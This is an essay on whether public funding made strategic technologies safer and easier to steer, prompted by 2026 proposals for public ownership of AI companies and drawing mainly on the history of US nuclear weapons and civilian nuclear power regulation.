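# Did Public Funding Make Strategic Technologies Safer and Easier to Steer?

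## How public funding might produce safety and control

Governments have paid for strategic technologies, meaning those that bear on national power or public safety, such as nuclear weapons, crewed spaceflight, the ARPANET (the research network that grew into the internet) and GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has come mostly from private companies. They work with minimal oversight, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on what the US government should do if it took direct control of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches capable humans at essentially all cognitive work). That arrangement came under political attack in 2026. In June Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would give the public half of the stock of the leading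 AI companies, and President Donald Trump also wanted to discuss federal stakes with the companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer had already objected, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that every major technological revolution brings the same demand for central control in the name of safety. Much of this dispute is about who gets the profits, but Sanders also wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". The older programmes can help test whether public money makes technologies safer and easier to steer.

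### Paying, owning and regulating

A public funding structure is the arrangement by which a state pays for a technology. The state can run its own laboratory with its own staff, as the US Navy does at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. It can own a site and hire an outside body to run it, as the US did when the University of California operated the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. It can give a grant. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, paid the biotechnology company Moderna to work on infectious disease years before the COVID-19 pandemic (Haddad, *Funding the future*). It can promise to buy the product. The US government was the dominant early customer for transistors and integrated circuits, and its orders drove manufacturers to make them cheaper and more reliable. It can hold shares. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi 2026,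 *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Several states can also pool their money under a treaty, as the members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have done since the 1950s.

These structures give the state very different amounts of power. A government that runs its own laboratory can order the staff to stop, whereas one that buys chips can only stop buying them, which does not halt production if the factory has found other customers by then.

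Funding is also distinct from ownership. DARPA paid for some of Moderna's research without owning the company. Sanders's bill would give the public half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, through a one-time tax paid in stock, without the state funding the companies' research. Regulation is separate from both. The US government certifies airliners and approves drugs that it did not pay for, and it enforces clean air law against private power stations. So when a state-funded technology turns out to have been safe, the funding may have contributed nothing to its safety, since regulation might have made a privately funded one just as safe.

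"Safety and control" covers caution, transparency and steerability. Caution is the effort, money or delay that people accept to prevent harm. Transparency is how much outsiders (legislators, scientists, the public) can learn about risks, failures and decisions. Steerability is the practical ability to slow, stop or change the purpose of a technology once it is under way. Legal power alone is not enough, because a legislature can go for decades with the legal power to end a programme but without enough votes to do it. A programme can have any one of the three qualities without the others. For example, engineers in a closed weapons laboratory may take enormous care and tell nobody about it.

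### Four channels, and the case against each

Advocates of public funding usually argue first that the profit motive discourages lengthy testing. A firm that delays a product for six more months of testing loses sales to a rival that does not, while a state agency has no sales to lose. Klee Dienes, a defence software founder whom Haddad interviewed, adds that venture capitalists look for a "moat", meaning whatever keeps competitors from building on a startup's work, whereas governments have tended to want open standards that anyone can use.

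The standard reply is that a state without a profit motive may have a stronger motive to move quickly. Governments often pay for a strategic technology because they fear that a rival state will get it first, and falling behind an enemy is at least as harmful as falling behind a business competitor. The profit motive can also return through contractors. Dienes flew medical evacuation helicopters in Iraq, and in 2009 the Army issued his unit with radio software that opened to a blank screen and a menu of 17 numbered actions. He later worked in contracting and saw that this was because the job had gone to the cheapest bidder who could tick off a list of 17 requirements. The Army got exactly what the contract specified, which suggests that writing safety requirements into a contract may not be enough to make a technology safe.

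The second way public funding might produce safety and control is through conditions. Whoever pays can set terms, such as requiring the recipient to publish results, allow outside inspection, or pass a test before the next instalment. This needs no new statute, and the recipient agrees to the terms in advance. Enforcement is the weak point, because the state may end up policing itself. A single agency can even have a duty both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety, known as a dual mandate. The alternative is independent oversight, in which a body that does not run the programme reviews it and can publish findings or block decisions.

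There is good evidence from more ordinary technologies on how well a government holds its own bodies to a rule. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities that do the same job under the same American environmental laws. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), the sample included more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to break the monitoring rules, which let people find out whether the water is safe.

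Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to how compliance is funded and how violations are punished. A private manager can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager has to win the money politically. Public managers also face weaker penalties, because a fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator serves, and closure is seldom a credible threat. They note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

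I would not carry these figures straight over to rockets and reactors.

 

A city water board struggles to raise money for new filters, but a wartime crash programme has little trouble getting funds, so that part of the explanation doesn't transfer. Regulators' inability to credibly threaten closure does transfer, and the threat should be even less credible when the offender is the only body in the country doing the work. The gap between public and private facilities is also smaller in enforcement than in compliance. Public violators of the Clean Air Act were 20% less likely than private ones to be fined, but only 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction. According to Earnhart and Jacobson's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, however, managers of publicly owned facilities may respond more strongly than private managers when a regulator does step in,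 for reasons that have little to do with money.

Public funding gives a legislature the power to end a programme by refusing its annual appropriation, which it cannot do to a company with paying customers. Critics reply that cancelling a large programme may threaten jobs and contracts in legislators' own constituencies, and that a government that has put its name and money into a project has its own reasons to keep it alive. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, makes the same complaint about public shareholding, which would give the state an incentive to make sure that AI companies never fail.

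Sanders's bill partly addresses this by banning the use of the fund for bailouts. But it also forbids the fund to sell its shares, so the public could influence companies only through its shareholder votes. Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion and to pay each person about $1,000 a year at first (Cappelletti 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). A board that voted to halt a profitable line of AI development would therefore be reducing everyone's payments.

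The last way public funding might produce safety and control is through voters. A company's directors answer to shareholders, while the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm the seven members of Sanders's proposed board. He told Roll Call and other reporters that this would make the board's decisions accountable to the public. The familiar objection is that governments hide failures, and voters cannot punish failures they don't know about. Unlike firms, governments can hide failures through classification, which legally restricts information to people the government has cleared.

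A less familiar objection is that voters may understand the risks and still not want caution. Public utilities in the environmental study served customers and taxpayers who disliked higher rates and had the political power to block them, which is one reason the utilities left pipes unrepaired. But Konisky warned in the Indiana University release against treating his results as a simple case for privatisation, because the public can also lose accountability when a service is sold.

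### Why the record is hard to read

If government programmes had killed more people than private ones, we would learn little about the effect of public funding, because governments pay for bombs and rockets and private investors mostly do not. A lower death toll in government programmes would be just as hard to interpret. A state may step in only once everyone can see the danger, and the danger rather than the source of funding would then explain the care taken.

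A base-rate study, which uses how often something happened in the past to estimate how likely it is next time, gives an idea of how strong this selection is. In its sample of about 27 important innovations between 1880 and 2023, the US government controlled about 28%, meaning that it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Regulation alone did not count as control. The share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects that would cost more than a billion dollars today, adjusted for the size of the economy, and 24% for cheaper ones.

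Governments disproportionately fund wartime programmes and very expensive ones, and both war and high cost affect safety in themselves. War shortens testing, and high costs make cancellation embarrassing. Any comparison of public and private programmes that ignores this will credit or blame the funder for the effects of these circumstances.

These figures are uncertain, partly because the 38% represents only three projects out of eight. The wartime share nearly amounts to a comparison between one part of the twentieth century and all other periods, so some other change between the periods could explain the gap. The results also depend on how projects are coded. The aeroplane counts as free of government control because the Wright brothers were, although aircraft makers later worked largely on military orders. The sequencing of the human genome is coded the same way, although the US government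 started and largely funded the public project. Recoding just these two would raise the 28% to 35%.

Case studies have a different bias, because researchers tend to study technologies that are already famous. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which Vermeer says he chose mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. He finds none of them a perfect fit. The evidence is also heavily American. Jade Leung's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* models the relations between states, firms and researchers over the life of a strategic technology, but tests the model only on US aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. How a parliamentary system or a one-party state would have used the same money is mostly guesswork.

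Nobody can observe what would have happened without public funding. The historian Matthew Hersch told Haddad that the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support. He notes that Allied bombing destroyed the German experiments, Britain destroyed its own Colossus code-breaking machines in 1945, and the Soviet Union could not make semiconductors in volume. He may be right, but if so, there was no private computer industry in the 1940s to compare with the public one. It helps to have a comparator, a similar project with a different kind of funding. Konisky and Teodoro had thousands of comparators, but students of strategic technology are lucky to find one per case, and for the atomic bomb they have no private one at all.

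### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing is a further difficulty, which David Collingridge of Aston University's Technology Policy Unit described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. A young technology has few users, no factories and no lobby, so almost anyone with authority could redirect it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Ten or twenty years later the harm is known, but whole industries depend on the technology. The result is lock-in, in which an early design choice has become too costly to reverse.

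The best argument for public funding is that a state that pays for a technology from the start can steer it while that is still easy. Regulators of private industry tend to arrive late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of managing such hazards, notes that Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But the state is no better informed than anyone else, and it may be worse at keeping its options open. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists the features that Collingridge took as signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the Space Shuttle, the sort of projects that states pay for. Collingridge also blamed competition, including competition between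 nations, for narrowing the search for alternatives, and thought that experts who work for large organisations and governments lean towards optimism.

He did not think the trap was inescapable, and the later record supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the tension is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Societies have managed risks well when the cause of harm was already familiar, even if the technology was new, when engineers could build precautions into equipment and routines, and when the danger came from research rather than widespread use. They have done badly with newly discovered causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people react to an innovation, and with diffuse capabilities that nobody can define precisely, which describes frontier AI fairly well.

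That account counts civilian nuclear power as a success, though Collingridge regarded it as the worst case of his dilemma. The article credits several layers of backup and the small number of sites, each with a technically competent operator. But Collingridge warned about concentrating a technology in a few very large sites. Concentration seems to make a technology easier to run carefully but harder to abandon, so a programme can become more cautious while becoming harder to steer. A good safety record is therefore poor evidence that anyone could have stopped the programme.

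### What to ask of each programme

Four questions follow for any state-funded technology.

1. Who had the practical power to slow it, stop it or change its purpose?
2. Did they use that power, and was their reason harm, or only cost?
3. Who outside the programme could see the risks, and could they see them while the design was still open?
4. What did the comparator do, where there was one, when its owners faced the same danger with somebody else's money?

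## Nuclear weapons in the United States

The atomic bomb has depended on the state more completely than any other strategic technology. From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, and paid contractors to operate Army-owned laboratories and factories. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts American spending at about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Congress then made the government the sole lawful owner of the material for making bombs. If paying for and owning a technology enables a state to be careful with it, the effect should be visible here.

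### Caution in wartime

The project's physicists took the risk of a global catastrophe seriously. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller pointed out to a group under Robert Oppenheimer that a bomb would create heat without precedent on Earth, perhaps enough to start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that risk. The group rechecked its calculations, and Teller and the others soon concluded that the reaction could not spread.

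Nitrogen nuclei in very hot air collide and fuse, which releases energy, while electrons in the same air radiate energy as light, most of which escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. When Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation, they deliberately assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to expect, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, but it reached its minimum of about 1.6 only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air.

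The paper is dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test explosion, in New Mexico. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar to the paper's but cannot be sure. He also points out that the three physicists end by admitting that their argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis, and by calling further work "highly desirable". In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

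In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that nobody could have derived a probability from the physicists' analysis. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physics was sound, but a senior manager seems to have been willing to accept a risk to everyone alive that nobody outside the project knew about.

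Ord credits the team for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but objects that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the people checking badly wanted the answer to be no. He also doubts that their competence was a sufficient safeguard. In 1954, the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force, spreading fallout over a much larger area of the Pacific than planned. Los Alamos scientists had spent far longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere.

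The managers were less careful with smaller dangers. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the world's first reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. Compton approved the site knowing what a runaway reaction could do to the city, and chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, the one outsider with the authority to say no. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Compton explained that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have refused, and that "this answer would have been wrong".

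The pressure to hold the Trinity test on time came from diplomacy, as President Harry Truman was about to open talks with Stalin at Potsdam. But a storm was passing over the test site. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, explains that firing in the rain would have heavily contaminated the surrounding area, while postponing the test would have sent Truman into the talks without knowing whether he had a working bomb. A short delay was much safer, though more local people would be awake to notice the explosion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the test by an hour or two and fired at 5.30 in the morning, without having warned or evacuated the people living downwind.

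### After Germany dropped out

Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. The Alsos Mission, a US intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, looked for evidence of one. In late November 1944 it found strong evidence at the University of Strasbourg that the Germans had not got beyond research, although the last fears did not end until April 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called the Strasbourg documents irrefutable. He noted that he had them eight months before the Trinity test, in a passage reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

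The project did not slow down, and the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos over it. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave the American and British project on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that Groves had already said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. He showed that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

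Rotblat asked his colleagues at various times why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in Japan and were willing to leave the argument about its use until peace came, and others feared for their careers. He believed the majority had no scruples and were content to let somebody else decide. Their answers show that the programme could lose the reason for which many of its staff had joined without anyone having to decide again whether to continue. This does not mean that continuing was wrong, since the war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people.

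Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed in *The Franck Report* that the United States demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement to control the weapon depended on, and that an arms race would begin in earnest by the next morning. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

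The Franck Report addressed an argument based on public funding, that Congress and the public would demand a return because "so much taxpayers' money" had gone into the bomb project. It answered that the United States already had large stocks of poison gas, which polls showed Americans did not want to use even to end the war sooner. It concluded that the public could accept having paid for a weapon that stayed in storage. Nobody could put this argument to the public, because the report was secret. When James Franck took it to Washington, an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson put him off with an untruth, according to the Nuclear Museum. A panel of senior project scientists then advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

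In July Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade Roosevelt to start the American effort, drafted *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). He and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the original, found lists in the same archive file that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. He concludes that officials probably compiled the lists to retaliate.

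### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

Truman's administration first backed a bill, drafted with the Army's help, that would have left the military with strong control over atomic energy. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed Senator Brien McMahon's alternative. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 moved the whole programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five full-time civilians with a general advisory committee, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The AEC later gained a second mandate, regulating civilian reactors.

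Under Truman, who feared that officers might use nuclear weapons prematurely, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept physical custody of almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency on, the armed forces obtained custody of nearly every weapon, though they still needed the president's authority to use one, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Civilians remained in charge of production, and the Act did not slow it. The stockpile rose from fewer than 200 weapons in 1949 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

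The most ambitious attempt to steer the technology came the same year. Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to bring the Soviets in as partners, and Ord thinks Roosevelt was receptive until Churchill killed the idea. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations in June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations, and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviets wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. Negotiations dragged on while the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

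Scholars disagree about the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews two accounts. One blames the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. In the other, the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Full ownership of the technology gave Washington something to bargain with, but Washington was reluctant to give it up first. Stalin was already building his own bomb and may well have refused a more generous offer.

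### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and its force is measured in millions of tons of TNT instead of thousands. After the Soviet test of August 1949, Teller and his allies pressed for a crash programme to build one. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. All eight members present opposed the programme, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They argued that the hydrogen bomb had no natural limit on its destructiveness and could become a weapon of genocide, that making its fuel would use up reactor capacity needed for fission bombs, and that fission bombs were enough to deter the Soviets. Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed asking other countries to join in a pledge not to develop the weapon. The AEC's five commissioners then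 also voted against the programme, three to two.

The advisers knew the technology, and they urged caution because of the harm the weapon could do, at a point when nobody had a workable design. But their advice was not binding. McMahon, the senator who had led the move to put the atomic bomb under civilian control, now chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC and lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it too. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to review the matter. By Lilienthal's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and ended the meeting after seven minutes.

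*John Ward* (2020), a biography of the British physicist, quotes Truman's announcement that day that he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Four days earlier, Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing the Los Alamos designs to Moscow. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. This is unlikely to have encouraged later advisers to recommend restraint.

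Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb was a form of steering, since an elected president weighed conflicting advice and chose. He had the power to stop the bomb, but he believed that a rival would build it anyway. The public did not learn there was a decision to make until November 1949, after the advisers had reported, when Senator Edwin Johnson let the matter slip on television.

### Making the weapons safer

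Accidents became a more serious problem in the late 1950s. Bomber crews had carried earlier bombs with the nuclear core separate and inserted it during the flight, so a crash on take-off could not cause a nuclear explosion. The sealed weapons that replaced them had a plutonium core already surrounded by conventional explosive. Detonators on several sides were designed to fire at the same instant so that the blast squeezed the plutonium evenly. A crash or fire would most likely set off the explosive at a single spot and squeeze the plutonium unevenly. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if such a detonation has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The conventional explosive alone releases more energy than that, so the standard in effect allows no nuclear explosion.

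Two B-52 crashes tested the safety of American nuclear bombs. One bomber collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Conventional explosive detonated in two of the four bombs that fell at Palomares and in those at Thule, scattering plutonium over the ground and ice but causing no nuclear explosion. After the Thule crash, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air.

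One-point safety does not prevent a nuclear explosion set off by the weapon's own firing system. On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each. The break-up pulled out the rods that a crew would have pulled to release one of the bombs. Its timers ran, its parachute opened, and when it landed it sent a firing signal. There was no nuclear explosion because one switch, which a crew member had to set from the cockpit, was still in the safe position. Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, the government laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, reviewed the accident in 1969. He judged that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have closed the switch, and that the bomb lacked adequate safety for airborne alert. His memo stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser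 obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act more than forty years later.

Permissive action links address a different danger, the unauthorized use of a weapon. They are coded locks that keep the arming circuit open until the user enters the right numbers. In December 1960, members of the congressional atomic energy committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, took the problem to Sandia, which already had a suitable device. In June 1962, eighteen months after the visit, President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in National Security Action Memorandum 160. That was very fast for a weapon safety measure.

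The armed forces disliked the locks because a lost code or a jammed device could leave a weapon useless in a war. The Navy's missile submarines did not use them throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch, but the Air Force denies this.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who chaired the committee that linked the armed forces to the AEC, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. In normal storage and handling, the chance was to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash, it was to be no more than one in a million per accident. Nobody can confirm odds this low by trial, and Sandia's engineers found that heat could make circuits behave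 unpredictably, for instance by turning a charred circuit board into a conductor.

They therefore looked for designs that would fail safely whatever the circuits did. The system they chose encloses the firing components in a barrier against stray electricity. The only way through the barrier is a "strong link", a switch that opens the path only in response to a complicated pattern of pulses that a short circuit is unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier is a "weak link", a part the weapon needs to fire, which melts or breaks in a fire well before the strong link can fail. The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977.

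Thousands of older weapons lacked the newer safeguards. Bob Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, pressed the government to refit or retire them, and in 1974 his superior Glenn Fowler sent the AEC a letter warning about the bombs that aircraft carried on alert. The services ordered studies and did little for years. Refits competed with new weapons for money and factory space, and the Air Force expected to replace the old weapons soon. Officers also wanted a weapon that would always work when the president ordered it, and each added safeguard was one more thing that could fail. That concern was reasonable, but the services were weighing a military risk to themselves against an accident that would mostly harm civilians.

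On 18 September 1980 an airman working in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell about 70 feet and punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile carried a nine-megaton warhead, the most powerful on any American missile. Fuel leaked for more than eight hours before the silo exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The blast threw the warhead clear, and it did not detonate. The warhead had none of Sandia's newer safety devices. The Air Force refused to confirm to Arkansas officials that the missile had carried a warhead.

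Change came when outsiders with security clearance got involved. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told the Senate they were worried that the warhead on a short-range missile, carried by bombers on alert, might not be safe in a fire. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert aircraft that June. The House Armed Services Committee then commissioned a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell of Stanford, which reported in December, 22 years after Walske had set his limits. The panel found that, for some warheads, accidental nuclear detonation was a greater risk than the government had believed. Only about half of the stockpile had the strong-link system, and only about a quarter used the newer explosive that hardly ever goes off in a crash or fire. The Navy had rejected that explosive for its latest submarine warhead because it was heavier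 and would have reduced the missile's range.

### The production sites

The factories that made plutonium and uranium for the weapons caused documented environmental harm. At Hanford in Washington State, where reactors produced plutonium from 1944 to 1987, the government left 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, and roughly a million gallons have leaked into the soil. The AEC and its successor, the Department of Energy, set their own rules for most of this period and argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the weapons plants from ordinary waste law. A federal court rejected that argument in 1984, in a case environmental groups brought over a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, the factory near Denver that made plutonium cores, and its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5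 million.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2019 that the department's expected clean-up bill for these sites had grown from $163 billion in 2011 to $268 billion in 2017, even though the department had spent about $40 billion on the work. The estimate rose to $377 billion in 2018, mostly because of Hanford. The department's total environmental liability, which also covers its other sites and waste disposal, has since passed $500 billion. Konisky and Teodoro's explanation of why public power plants break environmental rules fits the case well, since a regulator could not credibly threaten to close the only source of plutonium. The contractors had little reason to object either, because the government covered their costs.

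### No private bomb to compare

No company has built a nuclear weapon on its own account, so there is no private programme to compare with the American one. The 1946 Act called for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Ord treats the attempts by five powers during the Second World War as something of a natural experiment, but all five were state programmes. They can help to show what secrecy or scientific talent contributed, but not what public funding did. A company that owned the Goldsboro bombs might have fitted better switches for fear of lawsuits, or skipped them to save money. No one can tell whether Hanford's tanks leaked because the state owned them or because people were making plutonium in a hurry.

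A narrower comparison is possible within the programme, because the owner stayed the same while outside scrutiny varied. The locks followed a visit by legislators, the waste rules followed a lawsuit, and the withdrawal of the alert missile followed testimony to the Senate, whereas Peurifoy's warnings through official channels had achieved little in sixteen years. These are only a few cases, and by 1990 the end of the Cold War had also made it much easier to take weapons off alert.

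## Civilian nuclear power

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology so that private companies could build power stations. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was still producing nuclear weapons, to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Electric utilities would own the commercial reactors. The AEC did much of the research in its own laboratories, subsidised some of the companies' own, waived fuel charges in its demonstration programme for seven years, and decided who got a licence.

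The government was in more of a hurry than the companies to develop nuclear power. J. Samuel Walker, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official historian, explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2000) that the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. But officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first, and they wanted to show that nuclear energy had peaceful uses. The utilities expected no quick profits and worried about accidents. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) build six pilot plants itself, arguing that public ownership would be faster.

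### Promoter and regulator

That same year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that nobody knew enough to say the reactor would be safe there. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The governor of Michigan asked for the experts' report, but the AEC refused. The commissioners approved construction by three to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, acknowledged that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit with such questions open, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

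The AEC required the company to settle the safety questions before running the reactor, which eventually got its operating licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though very little radioactivity escaped.

Walker doesn't think the AEC ignored safety. Its staff wrote careful rules, and its reviewers objected to reactors near earthquake faults at Bodega Head and Malibu in California. The utilities built neither reactor. He argues that officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than to assume that anyone would build the reactors. In 1957, Congress responded to the Lake Erie dispute by requiring the AEC to publish the expert committee's reports and hold a public hearing on every application. Congressional staff also considered giving regulation to a separate agency, but concluded that it would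 struggle to recruit qualified people.

### The accident study and the liability cap

Utilities and manufacturers would not go ahead without protection against the cost of a catastrophe. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, more than they had offered any other industry, but General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided additional coverage. Before legislating, the congressional atomic energy committee asked the AEC how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven, one of the AEC's laboratories, responded in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. They guessed that the chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and said there was too little operating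 experience for a better estimate.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government would cover another $500 million per accident, bringing the total to $560 million, or 8% of Brookhaven's worst-case property damage. For losses above that total, victims would have to appeal to Congress. The $500 million was a fairly arbitrary compromise between offering unlimited cover and avoiding a "blank check", according to Walker's earlier book, *Containing the Atom* (1992).

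A cap on liability weakens a reactor owner's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, because the owner does not pay for damage above the cap. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that reactor owners pay into after an accident. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that charging owners according to their reactors' risk would improve safety more than the equal payments the law required.

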